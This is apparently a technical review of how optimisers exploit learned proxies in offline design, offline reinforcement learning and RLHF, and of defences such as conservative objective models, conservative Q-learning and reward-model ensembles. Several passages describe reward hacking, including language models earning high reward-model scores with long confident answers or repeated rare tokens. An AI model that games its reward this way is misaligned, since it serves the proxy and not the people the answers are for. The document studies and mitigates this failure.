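# Conservative and Regularised Objectives Against Exploitation of Learned Proxies

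## How optimisers exploit a learned proxy

In engineering design, robotics and the training of language models, people often want to maximise something that is too expensive to measure at every step. They train a model on existing measurements and search for whatever it scores highest. A hard search tends to find candidates that the model overrates. Conservative and regularised objectives change what the search maximises, so that a high score counts for less where few measurements support it.

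*Design-Bench* (Trabucco, Geng and colleagues, 2022), a collection of test problems for design searches, includes the task of finding the body that makes Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, run fastest. Sixty numbers set the size, orientation and position of its limbs. The search starts with 25,009 bodies whose scores are known, and no other body can be tested until the search is over. A physics simulator supplies the scores here, but a real project would have to build the robots. The running speed is the *true objective*, f. A neural network trained on the 25,009 examples to predict speed is the *proxy*, g, and the search maximises g in place of f. Any body that the search might propose is a *candidate*. A protein designer with a table of old laboratory results is in the same position, with amino-acid sequences as candidates.

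Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Offline Model-Based Optimization*, a review of the field, set out the usual procedure. Training chooses the network's weights so that the squared error (g(x) − y)², averaged over the measured pairs of design x and score y, is as small as possible. The search then starts from some body x and moves it uphill on the proxy, over and over:

x ← x + η ∇g(x)

Here ∇g(x) is the direction in which g rises fastest and η is the step size. This is gradient ascent, and after a fixed number of steps the designer takes the last x as the answer. The search never evaluates f. When g(x) keeps rising while f(x) stalls or falls, the search is exploiting the proxy, which is also called over-optimisation or reward hacking.

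### Three settings

Designing the robot body is an example of *offline model-based optimisation*, which means finding a better design from a fixed set of scored designs, with no new measurements. Without new measurements, the proxy's errors remain uncorrected throughout the search. An online search tests its highest-rated candidates as it goes, so an overrated one soon receives a true score, which is used to update the proxy.

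*Offline reinforcement learning* uses a log of an earlier policy's actions and the rewards that followed to learn a new policy, which is a rule for choosing actions. The proxy is typically an estimate of the total future reward after each action. Many algorithms train that estimate partly on its own value for the best-looking next action, so overrating an action late in a task also raises the scores of the actions that lead to it. Theorists in this area recommend pessimism, which means choosing as if the worst case consistent with the data were true when the data cover only some of the options. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) extends this principle to language models.

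*Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) optimises a language model against a learned proxy. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes three steps. Developers first train a model that can follow a user's questions. They then collect human preferences between answers and train a reward model to predict them. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model so that its answers earn higher scores from the reward model. The reward model is the proxy, the candidates are texts, and the true objective is the quality that people would find in the answers. The *reference policy* is usually the language model before reinforcement learning. Lambert's examples of exploitation include long, confident-sounding answers that score well without being more helpful, and rare tokens repeated because a quirk of the reward model gives them high scores.

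Definitions of reward hacking differ. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) counts a policy as reward hacking only if it ends up with a lower true reward than the reference policy. This excludes a run that gains a lot of true reward and then loses most of that gain, even though its user would have done better to stop earlier. The broader definition, a rising proxy with a stalled or falling true objective, covers both cases.

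### Overrating from selection alone

A proxy can be right on average and still overrate the candidate that scores highest. Suppose that 1,000 candidates are all worth exactly 0, and that the proxy's error on each is an independent draw from a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1). The expected error is zero for any candidate chosen in advance, but the highest of the 1,000 scores averages about 3.2, so the proxy overrates the top candidate by that much. *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024) gives the formula behind this figure, which approximates the expected maximum of n such draws as (0.2069 ln(ln n) + 0.942)⁴.

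The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler described this effect in 2006 as the optimizer's curse. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof that needs no normal distribution, only unbiased scores. Let a be the candidate with the highest score and b the one that is truly best. Because f(b) is at least f(a), and g(a) is at least g(b),

g(a) − f(a) ≥ g(a) − f(b) ≥ g(b) − f(b)

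The identity of b does not depend on the scores, so the last term averages zero. The overrating of the chosen candidate therefore averages zero or more.

How large it is depends on the number of candidates, though the growth is slow:

| Candidates, all of equal true value | Average overrating of the best-looking one, in standard deviations of the error |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 2.51 |
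| 1,000 | 3.24 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.87 |

The first two rows come from Smith and Winkler, the third from the tables in *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, and the last two from the formula above. Ma and Zhao (2026) call the effect a selection tax in *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?*. They prove that the tax is at most 2σ√(ln N) for N candidates whose errors have mean zero, scale σ and tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, and that in some cases it grows at that rate.

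The chosen candidate is overrated most when all candidates have equal true values. With three candidates worth −Δ, 0 and Δ, the overrating falls from 0.85 at Δ = 0 to 0.54 at Δ = 1 and 0.07 at Δ = 3, while the chance of choosing the best one rises from 0.33 to 0.73 and 0.98. These numbers are from *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007). The original article gave the overrating at Δ = 1 as 0.22 because of a simulation error, and Ben-Haim's notes still reproduce the old figures. Correlated errors also reduce the overrating. A learned proxy usually gives similar scores to similar designs, so choosing among a thousand near-copies of one body produces less overrating than choosing among a thousand unrelated bodies.

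High measured accuracy does little to protect a proxy from exploitation. R², the share of the variation in true scores that a proxy explains, is an average over many candidates, but a search picks only one. Ma and Zhao prove that a proxy with R² arbitrarily close to 1 can still rank the worst candidate first. For example, if a proxy grossly overrates one candidate in a thousand, a check on 100 random candidates will miss the problem about nine times in ten. A search over 1,000 random candidates has a 63% chance of including at least one overrated candidate, and if the overrating is large enough, the search will then return one. In Ma and Zhao's experiments, which covered 432 fitted proxies, the rank correlation between R² and the value lost by trusting the proxy's choice varied by condition and was as low as 0.33.

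Smith and Winkler's remedy was to treat scores as noisy evidence and pull them back towards a prior estimate. If true values and errors are normally distributed around 0 with variances τ² and σ², the corrected score is g(x) multiplied by τ²/(τ² + σ²). Ben-Haim objects that somebody has to supply those distributions. When every candidate has the same σ, the correction multiplies every score by the same factor, so the designer picks the same candidate with a less extreme forecast. The choice changes only when the proxy is less reliable for some candidates than for others, as is normal away from the data.

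### Overrating from extrapolation

An invented example with one design variable shows extrapolation error without any noise. Suppose a robot's performance depends on leg length x as f(x) = 2x − x², which peaks at 1 when x = 1 and falls to 0 at x = 2. The measured robots have leg lengths spread evenly between 0 and 0.5, and every measurement is exact. The best-fitting straight line is g(x) = 1.5x + 0.04, which has an R² of 0.99 and is never off by more than 0.05 within the measured range. Gradient ascent on this line keeps increasing x. The proxy predicts 1.54 at x = 1, where true performance is 1, and 3.04 at x = 2, where true performance is 0. Measuring more robots from the same range would not help, since the line already fits them almost perfectly.

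The proxy g is the true objective f plus an error e, so the search climbs ∇g = ∇f + ∇e. Close to the data, the slope of f dominates, and the true objective improves along with the proxy's score. As f nears its peak, ∇f shrinks to zero and the search follows only the error's slope. In the example this happens at x = 1, where the slope of f is 0 and the slope of e is 1.5. *Black-Box Optimization From Small Offline Datasets via Meta Learning with Synthetic Tasks* (2026) builds on a related theoretical result from 2025 that the gap between the gradients of the proxy and the true objective bounds how well a gradient-based search performs.

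A neural network is far more flexible than a straight line, but outside the data its shape also depends more on its architecture and training than on any measurement. For Ant, it can go wrong in sixty directions instead of one. Trabucco and colleagues compare the results to adversarial examples, which are inputs tuned to make a network give a wrong answer. An ordinary network returns a single number with no indication of how reliable it is, so the search can enter a region where the proxy overestimates performance "without warning", as *Support-Proximity Augmented Diffusion Estimation for Offline Black-Box Optimization* (2026) puts it.

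Selection error from well-behaved noise grows very slowly with the number of candidates, increasing by only half when the search goes from a thousand candidates to a million. Extrapolation error can grow much faster because the errors themselves get larger as the search moves away from the training data. In the theoretical analysis of *On the Learnability of Offline Model-Based Optimization* (2026), the mismatch between the training data and near-optimal designs is the dominant source of optimisation error. In practice the two errors occur together, since any search that compares candidates far from the data also selects among their larger errors.

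### Staying near the data and improving on it

Confining the search to the measured range guards against exploitation but also prevents any improvement on the best measured design. In the leg-length example, the best measured robot has x = 0.5 and is worth 0.75. Every length between 0.5 and 1.5 beats it, but all of those lie outside the data. A search allowed to move too far from the data ends up beyond 1.5, with a robot worse than one the designer already had. Trabucco and colleagues regard this conflict as one of the core difficulties of the field. They argue that in almost all practical problems the best designs lie in the tail of the data's distribution, so a search that stays very close to the bulk of the data may never reach them.

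It is still reasonable to hope for improvement without new measurements when the objective has separate parts. Trabucco and colleagues use the function f(x, y) = −x² − y², whose best point is (0, 0). A data set may hold some points with a good x and others with a good y, but none with both. If the proxy captures the separate contributions of x and y, an optimiser can use it to combine good values of each. In their demonstration, plain gradient ascent found a point much better than any in the data, with familiar coordinates in a new combination. How far a search can safely go therefore depends on what the proxy has learned about the problem's structure as well as on distance from the data. For some data sets, no method can identify the best design.

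According to Huang and colleagues, a well-designed pessimistic method can guarantee a policy that performs comparably to the best policy the data cover adequately, and never much worse than the reference policy. A method that simply maximises the learned reward needs data that cover every candidate policy. The value of the pessimistic guarantee depends on whether the log contains enough good behaviour for the best covered policy to be a good one.

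### Where a defence can act

One defence is to change how the proxy is trained. Conservative objective models, for example, learn to give lower scores to candidates unlike the training data. The later search runs as before.

A conservative method can also leave the proxy's training unchanged and discount each score by the proxy's uncertainty. The common way to estimate this uncertainty is to train an *ensemble* of K separate proxies, g₁ to g_K. Their average score m(x) replaces the single score, and their disagreement s(x) is the measure of uncertainty.

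s(x)² = (1/K) Σₖ (gₖ(x) − m(x))²

The search then maximises m(x) − λ s(x), a lower confidence bound, where λ sets the size of the discount. Online searches often add a bonus for uncertainty instead, because testing an uncertain candidate provides new information. An offline search gets no new information from the candidate, so the uncertainty only adds risk. The discount works only if the members disagree where they are wrong. In the leg-length example, straight lines fitted to all the robots would coincide, so s(x) would be 0 at every length.

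The remaining place is the search itself, where a penalty charges for distance from the data or from a reference policy. For a new policy p and a reference policy q, the objective becomes the average proxy score under p minus β times a measure of how far p has moved from q. The coefficient β is the penalty strength. According to Lambert, most RLHF implementations as of 2026 use the *KL divergence* for this purpose, which averages the logarithm of the probability ratio over the new policy's choices:

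KL(p‖q) = Σₓ p(x) log(p(x)/q(x))

The *chi-squared divergence* uses the square of the ratio's departure from 1:

χ²(p‖q) = Σₓ q(x) (p(x)/q(x) − 1)²

Huang and colleagues put a factor of one half in front of the sum, which only changes the scale of β. Both divergences are zero when the policies are identical, but they differ widely when some probability rises steeply. Suppose the reference policy gives a certain answer with probability 0.001, and training raises this to 0.01 while all other answers shrink in proportion. The KL divergence is then 0.014 and the chi-squared divergence 0.081. If training raises the probability to 0.1 instead, the KL divergence grows about 26-fold, to 0.37, and the chi-squared divergence 121-fold, to 9.8. Neither formula contains the true objective, so either penalty is as large for a move towards better answers as for an equally large move towards overrated ones.

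## Training the proxy to score unfamiliar candidates lower

Ordinary training corrects a proxy's scores only for the measured candidates, and a search soon moves beyond them. *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization* (Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues, 2021) proposed also running the search during training and lowering the score of whatever it finds, on the assumption that the proxy probably overrates it.

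### The training loop and the final search

A *conservative objective model* is an ordinary neural network with two extra terms in its training loss. One round of training goes as follows:

1. Draw some measured designs x₀ with their scores y.
2. From each x₀, take 50 steps of gradient ascent on the proxy as it currently stands. The ascent ends at a design x_T, which the proxy usually rates well above x₀.
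3. Adjust the network's weights slightly to lower the average score of these endpoints, raise the average score of the measured designs, and bring the prediction for each measured design closer to its y.
4. Return to step 1. The new weights lead the ascent to new endpoints.

With D for the distribution of measured designs, μ for the distribution of endpoints and E for an average, the full loss is

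L(g) = α ( E_{x∼μ}[g(x)] − E_{x∼D}[g(x)] ) + ½ E_{(x,y)∼D}[(g(x) − y)²]

The last term is the usual regression loss, and setting α = 0 leaves only that term. Trabucco and colleagues adjust α during training to keep the difference between the two averages below a threshold τ. Their algorithm listing omits the ½. This omission halves the effect of a given α, so anyone reusing a value of α should check which version the code uses.

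The penalty includes a term that raises the scores of measured designs because a network's scores are linked. Lowering only the endpoints' scores would lower those of the measured designs too, and the proxy would underrate even familiar candidates. The penalty is the endpoints' average score minus the measured designs' average score, so subtracting the same amount from every score does not reduce it, and training has to lower the endpoints relative to the measured designs. This lowers good endpoints along with overrated ones, because no measurement exists to tell them apart.

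The final search runs 50 steps of plain gradient ascent on the finished proxy, starting from the best measured design. Trabucco and colleagues use the same number of steps in training and in the search so that the search stays within the region where training has lowered the scores. They standardise the inputs and scores first, and for designs made of d continuous numbers they set the step size η to 0.05√d, which is about 0.39 for the sixty numbers of an Ant body. For DNA and protein sequences, they run the ascent on continuous log-probabilities of the letters. The method needs only one network and no separate model of which designs are plausible, but every training round adds 50 gradient steps on the designs.

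Trabucco and colleagues tracked the true objective during the search and found that designs optimised against a plain proxy reached good values and then deteriorated, while those optimised against the conservative proxy kept good values for longer. A user without access to the true objective cannot tell when to stop, so this stability matters more in practice than the highest value reached.

### How far the loss moves each score

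A simplified case shows what the two extra terms do. The calculation is not in the paper, but it uses only the loss above. Suppose that there are finitely many designs and that the proxy can give each of them any score, independently of the others. Let D(x) be the share of the data at design x, μ(x) the share of ascents that end there, and y(x) the measured score. The part of the loss that involves g(x) is

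α (μ(x) − D(x)) g(x) + ½ D(x) (g(x) − y(x))²

Setting its derivative with respect to g(x) to zero gives

g(x) = y(x) − α ( μ(x)/D(x) − 1 )

The loss therefore lowers a design's score if ascents end there more often than the data contain it, and raises the score if they end there less often. With α = 0.5, a ratio of 3 lowers the score by 1.0 and a ratio of 0.2 raises it by 0.4. Three invented designs with these ratios show the consequences:

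| Design | Share of data, D | Share of endpoints, μ | μ/D | Measured score | Learned score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.6 | 3 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 1.4 |

The average score over the data does not change, because the reduction for A and the increase for C cancel once each is weighted by its share of the data. Averaged over the endpoints, the score falls by 0.56. That is α times 1.12, and 1.12 is the chi-squared divergence between μ and D:

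Σₓ μ(x) (μ(x)/D(x) − 1) = Σₓ D(x) (μ(x)/D(x) − 1)² = χ²(μ‖D)

Conservative training thus builds a charge for distance from the data into the scores themselves, although nobody computes a distance.

The learned scores also rank A last, although it is the best of the three. These scores are calculated with μ held fixed. Once A's score drops, fewer ascents end at A, so its ratio falls and later rounds partly reverse the reduction. Still, the penalty can distort scores that the proxy would otherwise have fitted perfectly.

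The formula does not apply where there are no data. If D(x) = 0, the design contributes only αμ(x)g(x) to the loss, which keeps falling as g(x) falls, so no finite score is best. In a problem like Ant, this is true of nearly every endpoint. In practice, the drop is limited because the network cannot lower an endpoint's score without also changing the scores of nearby measured designs, which the regression term penalises, and because the endpoints move elsewhere as their scores fall. How far the scores drop therefore depends largely on how the proxy generalises from one design to another.

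The leg-length example, in which plain regression gave a slope of 1.5, makes this concrete for the least flexible proxy, a straight line. Suppose that both the training ascents and the final search take 50 steps with η = 0.02. A line of slope a then moves every design by 0.02a per step, or by a in total. If each weight update treats the endpoints as fixed, the conservative loss settles at a slope of 1.5/(1 + 48α), where 48 is one divided by the variance of the measured lengths. Starting from the best measured robot, with length 0.5 and true performance 0.75, the search gives these results:

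| α | Slope of the proxy | Final leg length | Predicted performance | True performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.50 | 2.00 | 3.04 | 0.00 |
| 0.01 | 1.01 | 1.51 | 1.70 | 0.74 |
| 0.04 | 0.51 | 1.01 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.03 | 0.53 | 0.43 | 0.78 |

With α = 0.04, the search happens to stop almost exactly at the best length, and the proxy's prediction there is below the true performance, as it should be with a conservative objective. But the predictions still rise with leg length. After 100 steps instead of 50, the length would be 1.53, with a predicted performance of 1.07 and a true one of 0.72, worse than the starting robot. The penalty has slowed the search without adding any information about where the peak is. It has also worsened the fit, since the flattened line is 0.2 too low for the best measured robot. A neural network can do better by fitting the measurements and bending downwards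 just outside the data, but only as far as its architecture and training allow. The measured robots also give no reason to choose 0.04 over other values of α.

### The lower bound and its conditions

Trabucco and colleagues prove a guarantee for the endpoints of the ascent. If x₀ is a random draw from the data and x_T is the endpoint reached from it, then

E[g(x_T)] ≤ E[f(x_T)]

On average, in other words, the trained proxy does not overrate the designs that the ascent finds. The proposition rests on several assumptions:

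- The true objective is Lipschitz, which means that its value changes by at most a constant L times the distance between two designs. The proxy is also Lipschitz, with a constant sufficiently larger than L.
- Training is gradient descent, continued to its limit, in the neural tangent kernel regime. This is an idealisation of very wide networks, in which each small training step changes the scores almost linearly in the weights. The kernel must be positive semi-definite.
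- The ascent has some chance of ending anywhere in the design space, which added noise can ensure. The analysis also smooths the data with Gaussian noise.
- The penalty strength α is large enough.

The bound applies to the design that the final search returns only if the search also takes no more steps than the ascents in training. Even then, it holds only in expectation and with an extra offset, which depends on the proxy's Lipschitz constant and on the design's distance from the endpoints of ascents that start at other data points.

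The kernel in the second assumption, G(x, x′), measures how much a training step at x′ moves the score at x. In each step of training, the penalty lowers the score of a candidate x in proportion to

α ( E_{x′∼μ}[G(x, x′)] − E_{x′∼D}[G(x, x′)] )

unless the Lipschitz limit prevents a further drop. A candidate that the network treats as similar to the endpoints loses score. One that it treats as more similar to the data gains score, even if nobody has measured it and its true value is poor.

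The bound applies to the average error, so the proxy can still overrate individual endpoints. Suppose the proxy underrates nine of ten endpoints by 1 and overrates the tenth by 5. The average error is −0.4, so the inequality holds, but a designer who picks the highest-scoring endpoint may well get the overrated one. The final search also starts from the best measured design, so its result is not a typical draw from the endpoints in the inequality. The paper's introduction claims that the models never overestimate values at unfamiliar inputs close to the data, which is more than the proposition proves. A user also cannot confirm that α is large enough, because that depends on how far a plain proxy would have overrated the endpoints.

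*Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhou and colleagues, 2020), from which conservative objective models take their loss, analyses the penalty with and without the term that raises the learned values of the data. Without that term, a large enough α puts every learned value at or below the true one with high probability, provided that the data include every action whose value the penalty lowers. In the three-design example, the scores of A, B and C would then fall by 1.5, 0.5 and 0.1. With both terms, the same guarantee holds only for the average value under the policy, but the bound is closer to the true value. The paper uses both terms because judging or improving a policy typically requires only its average value. In its experiments, the version without the raising term gave lower estimates.

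A 2025 variant supports keeping both terms. *Conservative Quantum Offline Model-Based Optimization* (Sotirov, Paine and colleagues, 2025) trains a quantum circuit as the proxy with the same conservative loss, but finds the endpoints with one ascent step instead of 50. The method was tested on synthetic functions, using 100 random data sets for each of the two main comparisons. On a one-dimensional function with many local peaks and only 10 data points, keeping both terms gave more useful designs than keeping either alone, and the full method avoided very poor results by staying closer to the data than the other methods. The tests used at most three design variables, so they offer little evidence about whether one ascent step would be enough in a space like Ant's.

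### Conservative values in offline reinforcement learning

Kumar and colleagues' conservative Q-learning (CQL) applies the same idea to the estimated future reward, written Q(s, a) for action a in state s. Training lowers the values of actions with high estimates and raises the values of actions in the log. The states always come from the log, so the penalty acts only on the choice of action. When every value is free to vary, each update shifts it by −α(μ/π_β − 1), which is the three-design formula with actions in place of designs. Here μ is now the probability with which the penalty selects an action, and π_β is the action's probability under the policy that produced the log.

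CQL penalises high-valued actions without first searching for them by gradient ascent. Its most common version penalises the soft maximum of the values in each state, log Σₐ exp Q(s, a), minus the average value of the logged actions. The gradient of the soft maximum weights each action in proportion to exp Q(s, a), so minimising it pushes the largest values down most. A program can compute the sum exactly for a few discrete actions but has to estimate it from samples for continuous ones. Kumar and colleagues report that this estimate becomes noisy when actions have many dimensions.

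A larger difference is in the regression target. The target for a design is its measured score, but the target for Q(s, a) is the observed reward plus a discounted estimate of the next state's value. The penalty has already lowered that estimate, so the reductions add up over the task. If each state adds an average reduction of c under the policy and the discount factor is γ, the total reduction is c/(1 − γ), which is 100c for γ = 0.99. A penalty that is small for a single decision can therefore dominate the estimated value of a long sequence.

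Kumar and colleagues also prove that, without approximation by a network, lowering the values during training gives the same best policy as estimating the return from the log and then maximising it minus a penalty for distance from π_β. The penalty is the chi-squared divergence, averaged over the states that the policy visits and multiplied by α/(1 − γ). *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) likewise equates the gap between CQL's values and the expected ones with the Pearson chi-squared divergence between the two policies. With a neural network, the equivalence in Kumar and colleagues' proof no longer holds exactly, because lowering one action's value also changes others.

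*COMBO*, by Yu, Kumar and colleagues, adds a learned model of how actions change the state. The program uses this model to simulate short sequences that start from logged states and reach states outside the log. Training lowers the values of the simulated state–action pairs and raises those of the logged pairs, while the regression term uses a mixture of both. Earlier methods with a learned simulator subtracted an estimate of the simulator's error from the reward. COMBO doesn't need this estimate, which Yu, Kumar and colleagues had found inaccurate when the task demanded unfamiliar behaviour. They also prove that COMBO's values are less conservative than CQL's under certain conditions. However, COMBO's extra coverage comes from simulation, so errors in the simulator enter the regression targets.

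### Smoother, invariant and less sensitive proxies

Other methods change the proxy without pushing particular scores down. Yu, Ahn and colleagues (2021), in *RoMA*, a name short for robust model adaptation, start from the observation that neural networks have steep, irregular slopes away from the data. Gradient ascent follows those slopes, so the method flattens them in two stages. In the first, training adds random noise to the inputs and minimises the prediction error under the most damaging small change to the weights. The second stage takes place during the search. Before each step from the current design x_t, the program looks for nearby weights θ that minimise

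‖∇ₓ g(x_t; θ)‖ + c ( g(x_t; θ) − g(x_t; θ_{t−1}) )²

The first term makes the proxy flatter at x_t, and the second, weighted by a fixed coefficient c, keeps the score there close to its previous value. The search then takes its step using the adjusted proxy.

RoMA assumes that a steep slope in the proxy is suspect, whereas conservative training assumes that a high score found by ascent is suspect. If a proxy overrates a wide region smoothly, like the straight line in the leg-length example, it has no irregular slope for RoMA to repair. Trabucco and colleagues point out that enforcing smoothness may not help either when the true objective is not smooth. Changing a single amino acid can sharply alter a protein, and flattening the proxy around such a change removes real information along with the errors.

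*Invariant objective models* give unfamiliar designs a mediocre score. *Data-Driven Offline Decision-Making via Invariant Representation Learning* (Qi, Su and colleagues, 2022) describes a proxy network that turns a design into an internal representation, a list of numbers, and then predicts the score from that list. A second network learns to distinguish the representations of measured designs from those of designs under optimisation. The proxy learns to fit the measured scores while making the two sets of representations indistinguishable. As in conservative training, the optimised designs change along with the proxy, taking one ascent step for each training step.

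If the match were perfect, the optimised designs would have the same spread of predicted scores as the data, and so the same average. Qi and colleagues argue that this roughly happens when the designs have moved far from the data. The proxy then scores the best measured design above a typical unfamiliar one, so the search gains little by going further. In the leg-length example, the measured robots average 0.42, so an invariant proxy would predict about that much for a length of 2. The true value there is 0, so the prediction is still too high, but the search is protected because 0.42 is less than the 0.75 of the robot it started from. Conservative training does not naturally stop at the data's average and can keep pushing scores below it. Invariance has a different drawback, since a representation that hides how new designs differ from old ones may also hide what makes some of them better.

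A penalty on *sensitivity* targets proxies whose predictions depend on the exact values of their weights. *Boosting Offline Optimizers with Surrogate Sensitivity* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) defines sensitivity as the probability that a random change to the weights shifts the proxy's average prediction by more than a set threshold. Training minimises the prediction error plus a multiple of this probability, while a second optimisation searches for the distribution of weight changes that maximises this probability. The penalty does not depend on how the proxy fits the data or how the search uses it, so a designer can add it to other methods, including conservative objective models. However, the definition averages predictions over the measured designs, so the penalty detects instability on other designs only to the extent that the same weights also cause instability on the measured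 ones.

Dao and colleagues also describe a 2024 method in which Hoang and co-workers try to match the proxy's gradient to that of the true objective, whereas RoMA makes the proxy's gradient small. Matching gradients is closer to what a search needs, because a small gradient can still point in the wrong direction.

### Conservative models as energy models

Kim and colleagues note in their review that many methods that guide a search with a learned score do not explicitly model the distribution of plausible designs. Beckham and Pal (2023) show in *Conservative objective models are a special kind of contrastive divergence-based energy model* that the conservative loss models this distribution implicitly. An *energy-based model* gives each design x a probability proportional to exp(−E(x)), where a network outputs the energy E(x). A standard way to train one is contrastive divergence, which takes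 a few noisy steps from real data towards lower energy, then raises the energy of the points it reaches and lowers that of the data. If the energy is −g(x), this is the conservative penalty, except that the original conservative method adds no noise to its ascent steps.

On this reading, training fits the product p(y|x) p(x)^α, where p(y|x) is the probability of the measured score given the design and p(x) is the probability of the design itself. The network has to represent both factors with a single output, g(x). For a rare but excellent design, the regression term pushes g(x) up while the density term pushes it down. Changing α shifts the balance between the two terms, but no value of α lets g(x) fit both.

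Beckham and Pal illustrate the conflict with designs that are points in a plane. Only points on a spiral are valid, and the reward is highest at the centre, which is not on the spiral, so the best valid designs lie on the spiral's innermost part. The original ascent produced samples with little variety because, without noise, it climbs to the nearest peaks. Adding noise restored the variety, but Beckham and Pal struggled to find an α that put samples both on the spiral and near the centre.

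They then trained one network for the density and another for the score, and drew samples with a noisy ascent on log p(x) + w g(x). With modest values of w, the samples moved towards the centre and stayed on the spiral. The evidence is a set of plots from one two-dimensional problem, but the conflict they illustrate follows from the loss itself. Separating the networks also lets a designer change w after training, whereas changing α in a conservative objective model requires retraining the proxy.

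## Discounting scores by the proxy's uncertainty

Conservative training builds caution into the proxy itself. With an ensemble, the caution comes from the rule that combines the members' scores.

### The mean, the minimum and the variance penalty

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three rules for combining the scores g₁(x) to g_K(x) of K reward models:

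- the mean, m(x)
- the minimum, minₖ gₖ(x)
- the mean minus a multiple of the variance, m(x) − λ s(x)²

The mean is not a conservative rule, because one member that badly overrates a candidate can pull the average up. The minimum overrates a candidate only if every member does, as Kolli (2023) points out in *Conflict-Averse Gradient Optimization of Ensembles for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization*. The variance penalty falls between them, depending on λ. In this invented example, five proxies score a familiar and an unfamiliar candidate:

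| Candidate | Five predictions | Mean | Variance | Minimum | Penalised, λ = 0.1 | Penalised, λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 1.8, 1.9, 2.0, 2.1, 2.2 | 2.0 | 0.02 | 1.8 | 2.00 | 1.99 |
| Unfamiliar | 0.5, 1.5, 3.0, 3.5, 4.0 | 2.5 | 1.70 | 0.5 | 2.33 | 1.65 |

The unfamiliar candidate ranks first under the mean and the weak penalty, while the familiar one ranks first under the minimum and the stronger penalty. The ranking switches at λ ≈ 0.30. A designer cannot tell from the table which choice is right. If the unfamiliar candidate is really worth 3, choosing the familiar one loses a full point.

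A value of λ does not carry over from one project to another, because the variance is in squared units. Multiplying every score by 10 multiplies the mean by 10 and the variance by 100, so λ must be divided by 10 to keep the same choices. Subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation avoids this problem. The minimum has no coefficient to set, but the size of the ensemble acts as one, because adding members makes the minimum more pessimistic even when the members are no less accurate. If the members' errors are independent and normal, the lowest of five scores averages 1.16 standard deviations below the mean, and the lowest of ten averages 1.54.

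Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) show in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* that all three rules come from one worst-case formula. An imagined opponent may shift weight towards the members with low scores, but pays β times the KL divergence between the new weights and equal ones. The candidate's score under the opponent's best choice is

−β log( (1/K) Σₖ exp(−gₖ(x)/β) )

With a very large β, the opponent can hardly change the weights and the formula gives the mean. As β approaches zero, all the weight goes to the lowest score and the formula gives the minimum. In between, the formula is approximately m(x) − s(x)²/(2β), which is the variance penalty with λ = 1/(2β). The two are equal if the scores are normally distributed.

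The approximation becomes inaccurate when the penalty is strong. For the unfamiliar candidate with β = 1, the exact value is 1.68 and the approximation is 1.65. With β = 0.25, the exact value is 0.90 but the approximation is −0.90, which is well below the lowest of the five predictions, so no weighted average of them could produce it. The variance is also hard to estimate from a few members. For normally distributed scores, the relative error of the estimate is √(2/(K − 1)), or 71% with five members, and reducing it to 10% would require 201 members.

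Hahami and colleagues suggest setting β to the coefficient of RLHF's KL penalty, so that λ would not have to be chosen separately, although they acknowledge that the two coefficients serve different purposes. They base the suggestion on a derivation rather than an experiment. The KL coefficient of 0.01 that worked for Coste and colleagues would imply λ = 50, but they used λ values of 0.1 and 0.5.

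Reward models learn from comparisons between answers to the same prompt, so adding a constant to all of a prompt's scores leaves the training loss unchanged. If one ensemble member scores every answer to a prompt 10 points lower than the others do, the minimum is always that member's score. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues prevent this in *Helping or Herding?* (2023) by adding a small penalty on the squared sum of the two scores in each training pair, which keeps the members' scores centred near zero.

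### The first reward-model ensemble experiments

Coste and colleagues measured exploitation using a design introduced by Leo Gao and co-workers, in which a large *gold reward model* stands in for human judges. The gold model in Coste's study had 7 billion parameters. A language model with 1.4 billion parameters generated two answers to each of 46,000 prompts, and the answer with the higher gold score was labelled as preferred. The proxies learned from these preferences and had 44 million parameters in the main experiments. Human annotators often disagree on about a quarter of such comparisons, so Coste and colleagues also trained proxies on data with 25% of the labels flipped. The five members of an ensemble used the same data and differed only in their random seed, which set the starting weights of the final layer and the order of the training examples.

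One test used *best-of-n sampling*, which draws n answers from the language model and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. With n up to 12,500, all three rules (the mean, the minimum and the variance penalty) beat the average single proxy, improving the final gold score by up to 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. Only the mean still led to over-optimisation with noisy labels.

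The other test trained the language model for 3,000 steps of proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. On their own, the minimum and the variance penalty reduced over-optimisation without eliminating it. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 prevented it without notably reducing performance. With a single reward model, preventing over-optimisation required a coefficient of 0.2, and the final policy was considerably worse.

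Disagreement among the ensemble members during training supports the explanation that the policy was exploiting individual members. With noisy labels, the variance of their scores grew about 2.5-fold when PPO maximised the mean, but by only about 20% under a variance penalty with λ = 0.1. Four members did noticeably better than three, a fifth added little, and the penalty worked across a range of λ. The ensembles also helped when the proxies were larger or were trained on more data.

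In this design, the gold model both labels the training data and evaluates the result. The proxies' errors come from limited data, limited size and random label noise. Real annotators may also have systematic preferences for superficial features, and all members of an ensemble would learn these preferences.

### Errors that all members share

Coste and colleagues built all the members of an ensemble from the same pretrained language model. Eisenstein and colleagues tested how much this shared pretraining matters. They pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and fine-tuned each one five times, giving 25 reward models per task and size. These reward models had nearly equal accuracy on held-out data, but their scores disagreed on answers that had been optimised against one of them, and disagreed more when their pretraining differed.

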